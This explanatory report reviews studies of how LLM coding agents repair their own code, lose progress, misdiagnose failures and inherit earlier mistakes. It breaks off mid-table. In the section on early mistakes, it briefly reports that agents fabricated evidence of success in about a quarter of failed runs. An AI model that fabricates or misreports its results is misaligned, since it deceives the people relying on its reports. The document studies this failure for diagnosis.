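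In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared spending a fixed budget on repairs with spending it on new drafts. They used GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of Python programming problems. Ten first drafts with one repair each had a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent drafts. Two first drafts with ten repairs each had a success rate 0.97 times that of 22 independent drafts. Repairing several different drafts once each worked better than repairing the same draft many times.

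Arimbur's newer comparison is more favourable to repair, at least for capable models. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the HumanEval problems with repair and 90.9% with five independent drafts, and repair used less than half as many tokens. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with independent drafts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Arimbur used greedy decoding for the repairs and random sampling for the drafts.

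### Damage while other faults remain

Stopping when every test passes doesn't protect the working parts of a program that still has a fault, because the model keeps editing the program and can break them. Agyekum and Santos measured this kind of damage in Terraform, a language for describing cloud systems such as networks, databases and storage.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations for 458 scenarios. After each attempt, the model received any errors from a syntax checker and a security checker, and it had up to five repair rounds. Agyekum and Santos compared 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions. In 24.8% of the pairs, the later version failed at least one security check that the earlier one had passed. Under a stricter definition, this happened in 5.2% of the pairs.

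The strict definition gives a regression rate of 5.2% and the broad one gives 24.8%. They differ because one check can apply to several parts of a configuration. If two storage buckets pass an encryption check and one then fails, the broad definition counts a regression but the strict one doesn't, because the other bucket still passes. The broad definition can also count a regression where nothing has changed, if one bucket passes and another fails in both versions. The true rate therefore lies between the two figures.

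Repair gains shrank over the rounds, but regressions remained almost as common. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% over the first three rounds, reached 83.4% in the fourth and fell to 82.6% in the fifth. By the broad definition, the share of rounds that caused a regression was 22.8% in the first round, peaked at 29.5% in the third and was 20.8% in the fifth.

Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds. That seems reasonable, but the small drop in the fifth round is weak evidence of harm. Configurations that passed every check left the experiment, so each round's average covers a different and probably harder group.

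By the broad definition, 36.6% of the broken checks passed again later, usually in the next round. Agyekum and Santos also report checks that alternated between passing and failing in 28.5% of runs, which resembles the cycles in the C++ experiment. That figure is hard to interpret because any such check must go from passing to failing at some point, yet only 13.8% of runs contained a regression. The two figures must have been counted differently.

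Rounds that caused a regression changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 in other rounds. Most involved adding, removing or renaming whole blocks. Large edits may cause the regressions, or difficult scenarios may lead to both large edits and regressions.

### Right and wrong diagnoses

An error message often shows that a program failed without showing why. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, the models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, which the message identifies, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. Olausson and colleagues tested the value of a better diagnosis by replacing GPT-4's explanations of its failures with explanations from human programmers. The share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

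A wrong diagnosis has the opposite effect, even on recent models. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 buggy Python programs, each with an instruction that pointed to either the real bug or a different part of the code. The wrong instructions were confident and specific. One said the bug was in the logic for turning right, when it was actually a misspelled method name. The table shows the share of programs that passed every test after one attempt, calculated from the paper's counts.

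| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

Jaiswal and colleagues asked the models separately whether the wrong instructions identified the real cause, and the models mostly said no. When asked to fix the code, the models still made the wrong change. As in Li's experiment, a model's answer to a separate question did not reliably predict what it did during a repair.

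Jaiswal and colleagues then followed the programs that a wrong instruction had made worse. The models got up to five more rounds, each with a failing test and a new wrong instruction. Programs that still failed got up to five rounds with failing tests and no instruction. Most never passed every test, and the paper calls the damage irrecoverable.

That conclusion is too strong. Each stage kept only the failures from the previous one, so the last stage consisted largely of problems the model found difficult. To isolate the effect of the damage, the researchers would have needed to run the same recovery rounds on the original versions of those programs. In a separate test of programs the models had failed to fix without any instruction, recovery also levelled off after two rounds.

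The models also used little or no reasoning and were limited to 5,000 tokens per reply. A reply that reached the limit without usable code counted as a failure. The paper reports that more reasoning didn't help, but the reasoning had to fit within the same limit.

A model's own diagnosis of an error can also mislead it. Li asked each model to locate the error in its own wrong answer and then gave it that location as a hint. With the hint, the share of errors corrected fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 of its 30 errors with hints and 5 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

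### Which choices change the rates most

The stopping signal has the largest effect on the damage rate. If Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped once a complete set of tests passed, its damage rate would fall from 29.3% to zero. With its repair rate of 6.2%, the long-run share of correct programs would rise from 17% to 100%, although repairing half of the incorrect ones would take about 11 rounds. Real tests are less complete. The Terraform runs also stopped when every check passed, but the models still broke working parts before then.

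The edit format made the next largest difference, at least for small models. On programs that started out correct, switching from single-block to whole-file edits cut the damage rate from 29.3% to 16.5% for Gemini and from 42.4% to 9.9% for Qwen. This is consistent with the link between large edits and regressions in Terraform, because a model can write out a whole file while changing very little of it. But the single-block prompt also included a request to name the most important bug, and the whole-file prompt did not. Jin and Chen's results suggest that such a request can produce false alarms, so the format may not account for the whole drop. Writing out a whole file is also much less practical in a large project than in a 40-line program.

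The repair rate depends heavily on both the diagnosis and the model. In the experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues, the share of programs repaired was 11 to 30 percentage points higher with a correct diagnosis than with a wrong one. In Arimbur's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually repaired 73% of its HumanEval failures, while Llama 3.1 8B repaired 30% of its own. Prompt wording had a smaller effect. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason through the error step by step raised its gain over two rounds from 6.7 to 12.2 points, though its results also varied between runs for other reasons.

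Li argues that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because the errors they still make are deeper. The evidence is thin, since the strongest of Li's three models made only 30 errors and its confidence interval overlaps those of the other two. In Arimbur's experiment, where the models could see error messages, more capable models generally repaired a larger share of their failures.

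## Finding where a session went wrong

Repair and damage rates describe an agent's average behavior, so finding what went wrong in one session requires reading its trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's steps. The last error message often doesn't identify the original mistake, because that mistake may have happened many steps earlier.

### Reading a failed run

When reviewing a session, it helps to mark the first error that mattered, the step where the agent could have noticed it, any later edits to the same code, and the last correct version of the files.

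*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which these points lie far apart. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history is tracked by the program Git. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6 it ran a Git command to get the name of the current branch and again got no output, although Git normally prints a name. The agent then wrote the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

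Someone who started from that message would examine step 23, where the command was fine. The agent made the error that mattered at step 2 and could have noticed it by step 6. The last correct state is the one before step 2.

If a task has hidden tests, the reader can use them to find the last correct state by rebuilding the files as they stood after each edit and running the tests on those versions. If a regression test passes at the start of the session and fails at the end, a binary search will find an edit that broke it. The reader tests the middle version, keeps the half in which the result changes, and repeats. For 30 edits this takes about five test runs. A target test may fail at both the start and the end, so the reader has to run it on every version to learn whether it ever passed in between.

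### Early mistakes and late symptoms

The Git example is extreme, but its order of events is typical. Zhao and colleagues gathered runs of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Of 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failure, and two people checked them against the full trajectory. The labels marked the decisive error, which led to the failure; the point of lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble.

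The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The chance to recover was usually shorter than these medians suggest. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, and in 39% of failures both came in the same step. A minority of runs stayed recoverable for much longer, 239 of them for more than ten steps.

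Lock-in means only that the agent did not recover. It might have done so with a hint or a restored copy of the files. The annotators also knew that each run had failed, which makes an early mistake look more decisive than it may have seemed at the time.

In 58% of failures, the agent went wrong by misusing or failing to check available information. The most common decisive error, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a message that `sudo`, a program for running commands as administrator, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder the task required, and set up a different one instead. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement accounted for another 15% of decisive errors, and missing knowledge for 24%.

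Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. In 24%, the agent detected that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong problem for a median of 21 more steps. Those runs accounted for 39% of the steps that Zhao and colleagues counted as wasted. Agents also fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually at or after lock-in, so the closing message may be misleading.

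Detecting errors as they happen is much harder than finding them afterwards. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already locked in. Of the runs it flagged, 82% had locked in, but it caught at most 29% of all locked-in runs. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. An agent that ignores a requirement can look competent to an observer who doesn't know the requirement exists, and giving the model the task's requirements rather than just the task's name raised its catch rate from 18% to 29%.

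Sometimes the agent itself identifies the problem and carries on anyway. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) describes an agent that had to recover database records from a log file. At steps 15, 25, 31 and 37, it noted that the file was missing. At step 37 it also mentioned that it could work with the five records it had. At step 38 it ran another integrity check on the same database, and the run failed.

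Pandya and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find this pattern in 44 runs of a small Qwen model. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the 28 others. The sample is small, and the result did not clearly repeat in 43 runs of a Gemma model, where 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). No person checked whether the flagged passages fitted the definition. Counting words such as "however" and "wait" predicted failure about as well. Of the 16 Qwen runs picked out this way, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the 16 Claude flagged.

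In the failed Qwen runs, the median first flag came 84% of the way through, far later than the decisive errors on the older Terminal-Bench tasks. A passage like the one at step 37 is therefore a good place to start reading backwards, but it is probably not where the session first went wrong. Any link between flags and failure may arise because hard tasks both give an agent more problems to mention and make it fail more often.

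### The right functions and the wrong patch

An agent that fails to fix a bug may never have found the faulty code, or it may have found it and written a bad fix. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, separated these cases in 16,758 trajectories from seven models and three harnesses. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Kim and colleagues compared each trajectory with the reference patch, the known correct fix, in three stages: searching for files, reading functions and editing functions. For each stage they calculated two numbers:

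```
recall    = relevant items the agent touched / all relevant items
precision = relevant items the agent touched / all items it touched
```

An item is relevant if the reference patch changes it. If the patch changes one file, and the agent opens that file and seven others, the agent's search recall is 1 and its search precision is 1/8. The table gives averages for one harness, SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified.

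| Stage | What counts as touched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Files opened | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Read | Functions seen | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Edit | Functions changed | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Low precision in the first two stages is not necessarily a fault, since an agent may need to read code that it doesn't have to change. Kim and colleagues classified each failed run by the first stage where recall fell below 0.5. If recall was at least 0.5 in all three stages, the agent had edited at least half of the right functions but still submitted a wrong patch.

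In two of the harnesses, 60% to 69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified were of this last kind for the five more capable models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and three Qwen3 models). In the third, where agents could only run shell commands, the share was 58% to 68% for three of the models but 33% and 40% for the other two. It was also much lower on PolyBench. With SWE-agent, the same five models edited the right functions in only 21% to 33% of their failures there, and in most of the rest they failed to find the right file or function. Whether bad fixes are the main problem therefore depends on the tasks. The five models solved between 45% and 66% of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, well below the best agents of 2026, whose remaining failures may be of a different kind.

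These measures show where an agent worked, but not whether its code was right. They also penalise a correct fix in an unusual place, though such fixes seem to be uncommon on SWE-bench. In 94% of 350 tasks that at least two models solved, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions.

### Good edits that later edits spoiled

Kim and colleagues then examined what happened between the first and last edits in the 914 SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that had edited the right functions but failed. They identified two patterns in which an agent loses its progress.

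The more common pattern, called confused thrashing, made up 29.1% of these failures. The agent edits the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survives in the final patch. In one Django task, GPT-5 had to fix how a function interpreted two-digit years. Its first edit took a wrong approach, and its second reworked the same lines without adding the missing logic. Two more attempts failed because they tried to replace text that was no longer in the file. The agent then gave up on that file and submitted a change to an unrelated one.

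In the other 10.6%, the agent wrote something close to the reference patch and a later edit spoiled it. Another Django task needed a check that a field's maximum length was set before the program used it. At step 34, Qwen3-32B wrote exactly the reference fix. At step 48 it made the same fix again but replaced a larger block of text and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the error. The last correct state was at step 34, and anyone who looked only at the submitted patch would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the task.

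Both percentages depend on rough rules. A run counts as nearly correct if its edits reproduce more than half of the lines the reference deletes and more than half of the words and symbols the reference adds. A fix that was incomplete from the start and never got worse can also meet this rule. Kim and colleagues compared the edits in the 97 nearly correct runs with the reference more strictly and found that five matched it exactly, 25 came close and 66 matched only in part. The written rule for thrashing is based on the number of edits and how little they resemble the reference, so it could include an agent that worked steadily on a wrong idea. Moderate changes to the thresholds moved the combined share of the two patterns from 39.7% to between 36% and 56%. A second annotator labelled 100 runs, agreed with the rules on the broad categories in 90 and found more lost progress in the other ten.

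The five exact matches are the strongest evidence. Kim and colleagues submitted the patch from the middle of each of those runs to the official grading program, and all five passed. All five runs would therefore have passed if the agent had saved a checkpoint (a saved state of the files that a session can return to) at that point and submitted it.

No agent ran with a checkpoint in this test. The patches were identical to the reference apart from spacing, so they were almost certain to pass. The five runs are 0.3% of the 1,607 SWE-agent failures that Kim and colleagues classified on SWE-bench Verified. Even if all 25 close matches were correct too, checkpoints would rescue only 1.9% of those failures. The simplest checkpoint would run the target tests after every edit to the relevant files, which would multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. In normal use, the agent doesn't have those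 tests. The result shows that agents sometimes destroy a working fix, but not how many of those fixes a practical checkpoint would save.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues tried to keep the agent on the right files. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, the harness told it that the file was relevant. This raised the share of tasks solved by 4.6 percentage points, but it requires knowing the correct patch in advance. They then used a vote instead, counting a file as relevant if at least three of the six other models had opened it. GPT-5 solved 69.0% of the 500 tasks with the vote-based messages and 66.0% without them. The messagesMessages led it to solve 39 tasks it had otherwise failed and to fail 24 it had otherwise solved.

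That result is inconclusive. A difference at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the messages had no effect (p = 0.08), and only about half of the files the vote selected were relevant. The messages are also about where to edit, so even a clear gain would not have shown that protecting good edits helps.

### What errors add in steps and tokens

A few errors in a session are normal, and the success rate differs only when many accumulate. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, searched 3,977 trajectories for Python error messages. The trajectories came from eight agents dating from October 2024 to January 2025. Runs with at least one error message solved 54.6% of their tasks, and runs with none solved 54.4%.

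| Error messages in the run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% |
| 1–2 | 58.6% |
| 3–5 | 54.9% |
| 6–10 | 52.1% |
| 11–15 | 37.2% |
| 16–20 | 28.0% |
| More than 20 | 22.6% |

Runs with one or two error messages did slightly better than runs with none, possibly because an agent that reproduces a reported crash before fixing it triggers an error message. Runs with more errors had more steps, with a correlation of 0.59. Each error may take extra steps to fix, or longer runs may have more chances to go wrong. Chen and colleagues call the analysis purely descriptive.

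Repeated errors are more useful than the total number of errors for finding where a session got stuck. Missing-module errors were the most common kind, but only 14% recurred within the same run. At least half of the database integrity errors recurred, and one type error came back 106 times in a single run. When the same message returns after an attempted fix, the agent has probably misdiagnosed the cause or failed to apply the fix.

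Failed runs also use more resources than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bugs that need changes in several separate places, found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones, depending on the agent. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study, SWE-Effi, in which unresolved attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average. It also cites measurements in which token use varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, so high token use in a single run is weak evidence that something went wrong.

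Costs rise quickly because the model rereads the conversation before each step. If every step adds one unit of text, the model reads n(n + 1)/2 units over n steps, so doubling a run from 20 steps to 40 almost quadruples the total, from 210 units to 820. The difference in price is usually smaller, because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Shortening the conversation doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38% of the tokens in tool output and raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. The paper also notes that the extra tokens in failed attempts go to repeated views of the same files, retry loops and work that continues after a passing solution.

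Raising the success rate through repeated attempts can take many more tokens. Liufu and colleagues measured token use for their model before they trained it to recover, restoring the files after each failed attempt. With up to five attempts per task, the model solved at least half of the tasks and used an average of 8.2 million tokens per task. To reach 60%, it needed up to ten attempts and an average of 13.6 million tokens, or 65% more. These averages include tasks that the model solved on its first attempt, so tasks that needed many attempts used even more tokens.

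### Whether length causes failure

Failed runs are longer and more expensive, but their length may not cause the failure. Task difficulty could explain both, because harder tasks take more steps and more agents fail them. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tested this explanation in *Beyond Resolution Rates* with 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

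Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful runs on other tasks. But when different agents were compared on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the failed runs tended to be shorter. Much of the usual link between length and failure therefore comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

The reversal doesn't prove that longer runs are better, because the second comparison is between different agents, and a more careful agent may both take more steps and succeed more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents did better when they read more of the code before editing it and put more effort into checking their changes.

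The content of an agent's steps can matter far more than their number. In one Django task, Claude Sonnet 4 took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36 in the same harness. Claude reproduced the bug, made one source code edit and ran several checks, and its patch passed. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

The lost progress that Kim and colleagues describe also has a mixed relationship with run length. Confused thrashing accounted for 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. But thrashing makes a run longer, and the rule for identifying it requires at least three edits, which are more likely in a long run. The share of runs in which the agent spoiled a nearly correct edit was about 10% to 11% in every quarter.

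The evidence therefore suggests that length accompanies failure rather than causing it, mainly because hard tasks and repeated repairs both produce long runs. Length could still have a direct effect, since none of these studies lengthened a run while keeping the task, the agent and the files the same.

### One bad step or slow drift

A session could go wrong through many small errors, each too minor to notice, or through one serious mistake. We can't tell which from average performance across many runs, because the average falls smoothly even if each run fails suddenly at a different time.

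Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, looked at the individual runs behind such a curve. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and programming, and asked for edits that a second instruction could reverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per spending category, then merge the files back in date order, which would restore the original ledger if the model made no mistakes. After each pair of edits, they scored how closely the result matched the original document, then started the next pair from that result, for 20 edits in all.

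The average score declined steadily. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ended with 81%, 73% and 72%. GPT-5.4 fell to 59% when the test was extended to 100 edits, although the losses slowed. In individual runs, however, a model would typically restore a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Better models had fewer of these large drops and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

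The risk of a sudden drop was also uneven. GPT-5.4 had one in the first pair of edits in 13.9% of runs. At a constant risk, about 78% of runs would have had at least one drop over ten pairs, but only 55% did. Some documents are probably much harder than others, and the later rounds often repeated kinds of edit the model had already managed.

The result needs qualifying for coding agents. Python was the only field where most models did well, with 17 of the 19 keeping the files essentially intact through all 20 edits. The edits also rearranged existing material, whereas a repair has to change what a program does. Each edit took place in a new conversation, so damage could pass from one edit to the next only through the document. The experiment therefore couldn't detect a model that gets worse as it rereads its own mistakes.

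Evidence from coding sessions supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Qwen3-32B lost a complete fix in a single edit at step 48. The early decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues found are also consistent with one serious mistake, but their method required annotators to name one such error in every failed run, so it couldn't have revealed a failure with no single cause. In the thrashing runs, the failure looks more gradual, since the agent makes several edits and none comes close to a fix.

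A reader should first look for a single bad step and the correct state just before it. If the code failed the tests after every edit, the last good state is the code the agent started from.

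## Testing whether the error persists in the conversation or in the code

After finding the step where a session went wrong, a reader needs to know whether the error persists in the conversation or in the files, because a fresh conversation can't remove an error in the files.

### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the two causes, an experimenter saves the conversation and the files just before a failed repair, then repeats the same request under four conditions. The first keeps both the conversation and the files. The second keeps the files but starts a fresh conversation. The third keeps the conversation but replaces the files with a correct version. The fourth starts a fresh conversation with the correct files. The success rates below are invented.

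| | Agent's own files | Correct files |
|---|---|---|
| Old conversation | 20% | 70% |
| Fresh conversation | 25% | 75% |

Here, a fresh conversation adds 5 percentage points and correct files add 50. Each gain is the same with or without the other change, so the error persists mainly in the files.

The fresh conversation has to include every requirement the user gave in the old one, or the agent loses information along with its mistakes. An agent that keeps the old conversation while the files change may try to edit lines that no longer exist, because the conversation describes the old files. The experimenter should tell this agent that the files have changed and have it read them again.

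Results also vary between identical runs. Ten runs per combination are enough to distinguish two successes in one combination from eight in another, but distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one takes about 100 runs per combination.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of the conversation alone, using a task that involves no files. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to five-letter words. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

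To find out why, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so any fall in accuracy had to come from new mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even though the history stayed the same length. They call this the self-conditioning effect. Smaller models also got worse over 100 turns of entirely correct history, so length had a separate effect. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a correct history, but also made more mistakes when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that a language model tends to produce the most likely continuation of its context,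 and a context full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Thinking models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, largely escaped the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also didn't refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough to prevent the effect.

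Two other remedies gave mixed results. Gemma3 12B did much better when it could see only the most recent turns. That works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, but a coding agent may need a requirement from 50 steps earlier. Prompting the models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors during the check and gained almost nothing.

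Leading coding agents now reason before they act, so this effect is probably weaker in them than in the non-thinking models of 2025. But a coding agent's next edit depends on what it has already changed, so it can't ignore its earlier work as the thinking models did here.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks, counting runs in which the agent repeated or built on its own mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) fit this pattern. They had no matching runs with a corrected history, so these percentages show how common the pattern is, but not whether the history caused it.

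### Wrong values that the model copies forward

A single wrong value in the conversation can persist without making the model less accurate at other things. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, on a long series of records. For each record, the model wrote a line that began with a running count of the records. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

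Serval then changed one of the model's lines, about 100 steps into each run, so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a message before each later record gave the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Continuing from the previous line was reasonable because the instructions called for a running count, but the model never detected the jump.

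Reminding the model once was less reliable than reminding it repeatedly. In another test, irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the correct count every time prevented all of these errors, while neutral text of the same length did not. When the model got only one reminder, just after its first error, the count stayed right until the end in four of 15 runs and never recovered in five. The other six recovered only for a while or ended too soon to judge.

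Serval supplied the correct count from outside the model. In a coding session, the closest equivalent is a new test result after each edit, which would give the agent repeated evidence against a false belief. The experiment used one small model and a trivial task, so it supports that idea only weakly.

### The same claim under another label

A harness labels each part of the text it sends to a model as a user's message, a tool's output or the model's own writing. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label affects how a model treats a mistake in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and asked it to check that reasoning. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or an entry in a memory block. They scored whether the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

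They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of the combinations, at least one outside label raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the wrong arithmetic when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory.

Repetition explains little of this. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning made Qwen2.5-72B reject it only 7 points more often. Setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, but without an outside label, added 17 to 23 points, and the memory label brought the gain to 53. Setting the claim apart therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the label for the rest.

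However, relabelling didn't significantly improve the final answers. The models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the wrong claim, so the label mainly affected whether they pointed out the error. The experiment also used problems where the model had already failed to correct the claim, and the experimenters knew which claim was wrong. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified the wrong claim every time, whatever the label.

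A separate test measured whether a wrong claim changed the model's answer. On problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source. Instructing the model to treat the memory as true raised the outside-source rate to 70%.

For coding, this suggests starting a new conversation and presenting the failed patch or diagnosis as somebody else's work to review. Chen and colleagues did not test code, so it is unclear whether this leads to better patches.

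### Early assumptions about what the user wants

A model can also go wrong by committing to an interpretation before the user has explained everything. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete task instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The six kinds of task included writing Python functions and database queries.

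Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces arrived in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. The models tended to write a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that solution after later messages contradicted it.

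Reasoning didn't prevent this drop on the Python tasks, where OpenAI's o3 fell from 86% to 53% and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 99% to 71%. The task in a running sum is clear, so a model can recover from an error by working out each step afresh, but here the mistake is a false assumption about the task itself. The reasoning models also wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

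On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the requirements arrived one at a time. It scored 77% when a final message restated all of them, and 91% when it received the same requirements in a new conversation. The last message contained the same information in the 77% and 91% cases, so most of the 14-point difference probably comes from what the model had already written in the old conversation.

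Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to collect everything the user has said into a summary, then starting a new conversation with it. The user should check the summary first, because a model that has made a wrong assumption may include it among the requirements.

Later work suggests the 39% drop is a poor forecast for current models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of drop in systems that look up documents, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The cause is also disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than a lack of ability.

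An experimenter can also keep only part of a conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence that all of a model's earlier replies can sometimes be removed, leaving only the user's messages, without making the conversation worse.

### Test results from an older version

Outside evidence can also mislead an agent if it describes code that no longer exists. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested this with 27 short Python tasks. For each task, they saved one correct program and one incorrect program. They then gave a model the correct program, varied the evidence that came with it, and let the model either revise the code or leave it alone. Because every run on a task started from the same code, any difference in damage had to come from the evidence.

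The table shows how many of 135 correct programs each model broke.

| Evidence shown with the correct program | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Current test report | 5 | 4 |
| No test report | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the old report | 2 | 17 |
| Old failure report, presented as current | 12 | 34 |

One task was to encode text by shifting each letter 4 places along the alphabet. An earlier, incorrect version of the program shifted letters 12 places. When the 7B model saw the correct program with the old failure report, it changed the shift from 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The report listed real inputs and expected outputs, but the failures it described came from the earlier version.

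For the 14B model, the difference between old and current reports was 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 37. The difference between the old report and neutral text was 13 points, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Any long, unhelpful text that accompanies a request to revise code may therefore cause part of the damage. The differences for the 7B model weren't significant.

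A harness can prevent this mistake by labeling each test report with the exact code version it tested and rejecting the report if the code has since changed. When Gao and colleagues applied this rule to their recorded runs, it blocked all 46 cases in which an old report had led to damage. This result was guaranteed because every old report came from a different version of the code.

The experiment presents the old report as a description of the current code, which is more misleading than leaving it further up the conversation. The closest real cases are a user pasting an old error message and a test command running an outdated build. Gao and colleagues also varied the age of the evidence in larger projects, but their agents completed too few of those tasks for the results to show much.

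### Errors that later fixes inherit

The best evidence about the files comes from *CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026). They collected 304 real bug fixes from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains. A chain is a series of requests in which each starts from the code the previous one left. All but three of the chains have three bugs, and the fixes within a chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. To avoid chains that were too hard, they kept only those in which Qwen3.7-Max could solve more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code.

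Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to fix a series of bugs under three conditions. In the first, the code contained the reference fixes for all earlier bugs, and the agent started a new conversation for each bug. In the second, the code contained the agent's own earlier patches instead, and the agent again started a new conversation for each bug. In the third, the code contained the agent's own patches, and the agent continued the same conversation from one bug to the next.

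The agents solved 58.9% of the bugs on reference code, 36.5% on their own code with a fresh conversation, and 36.9% on their own code with the conversation kept. The table gives the results by position in the chains of three, averaged from the paper's figures for each model.

| Code and conversation | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
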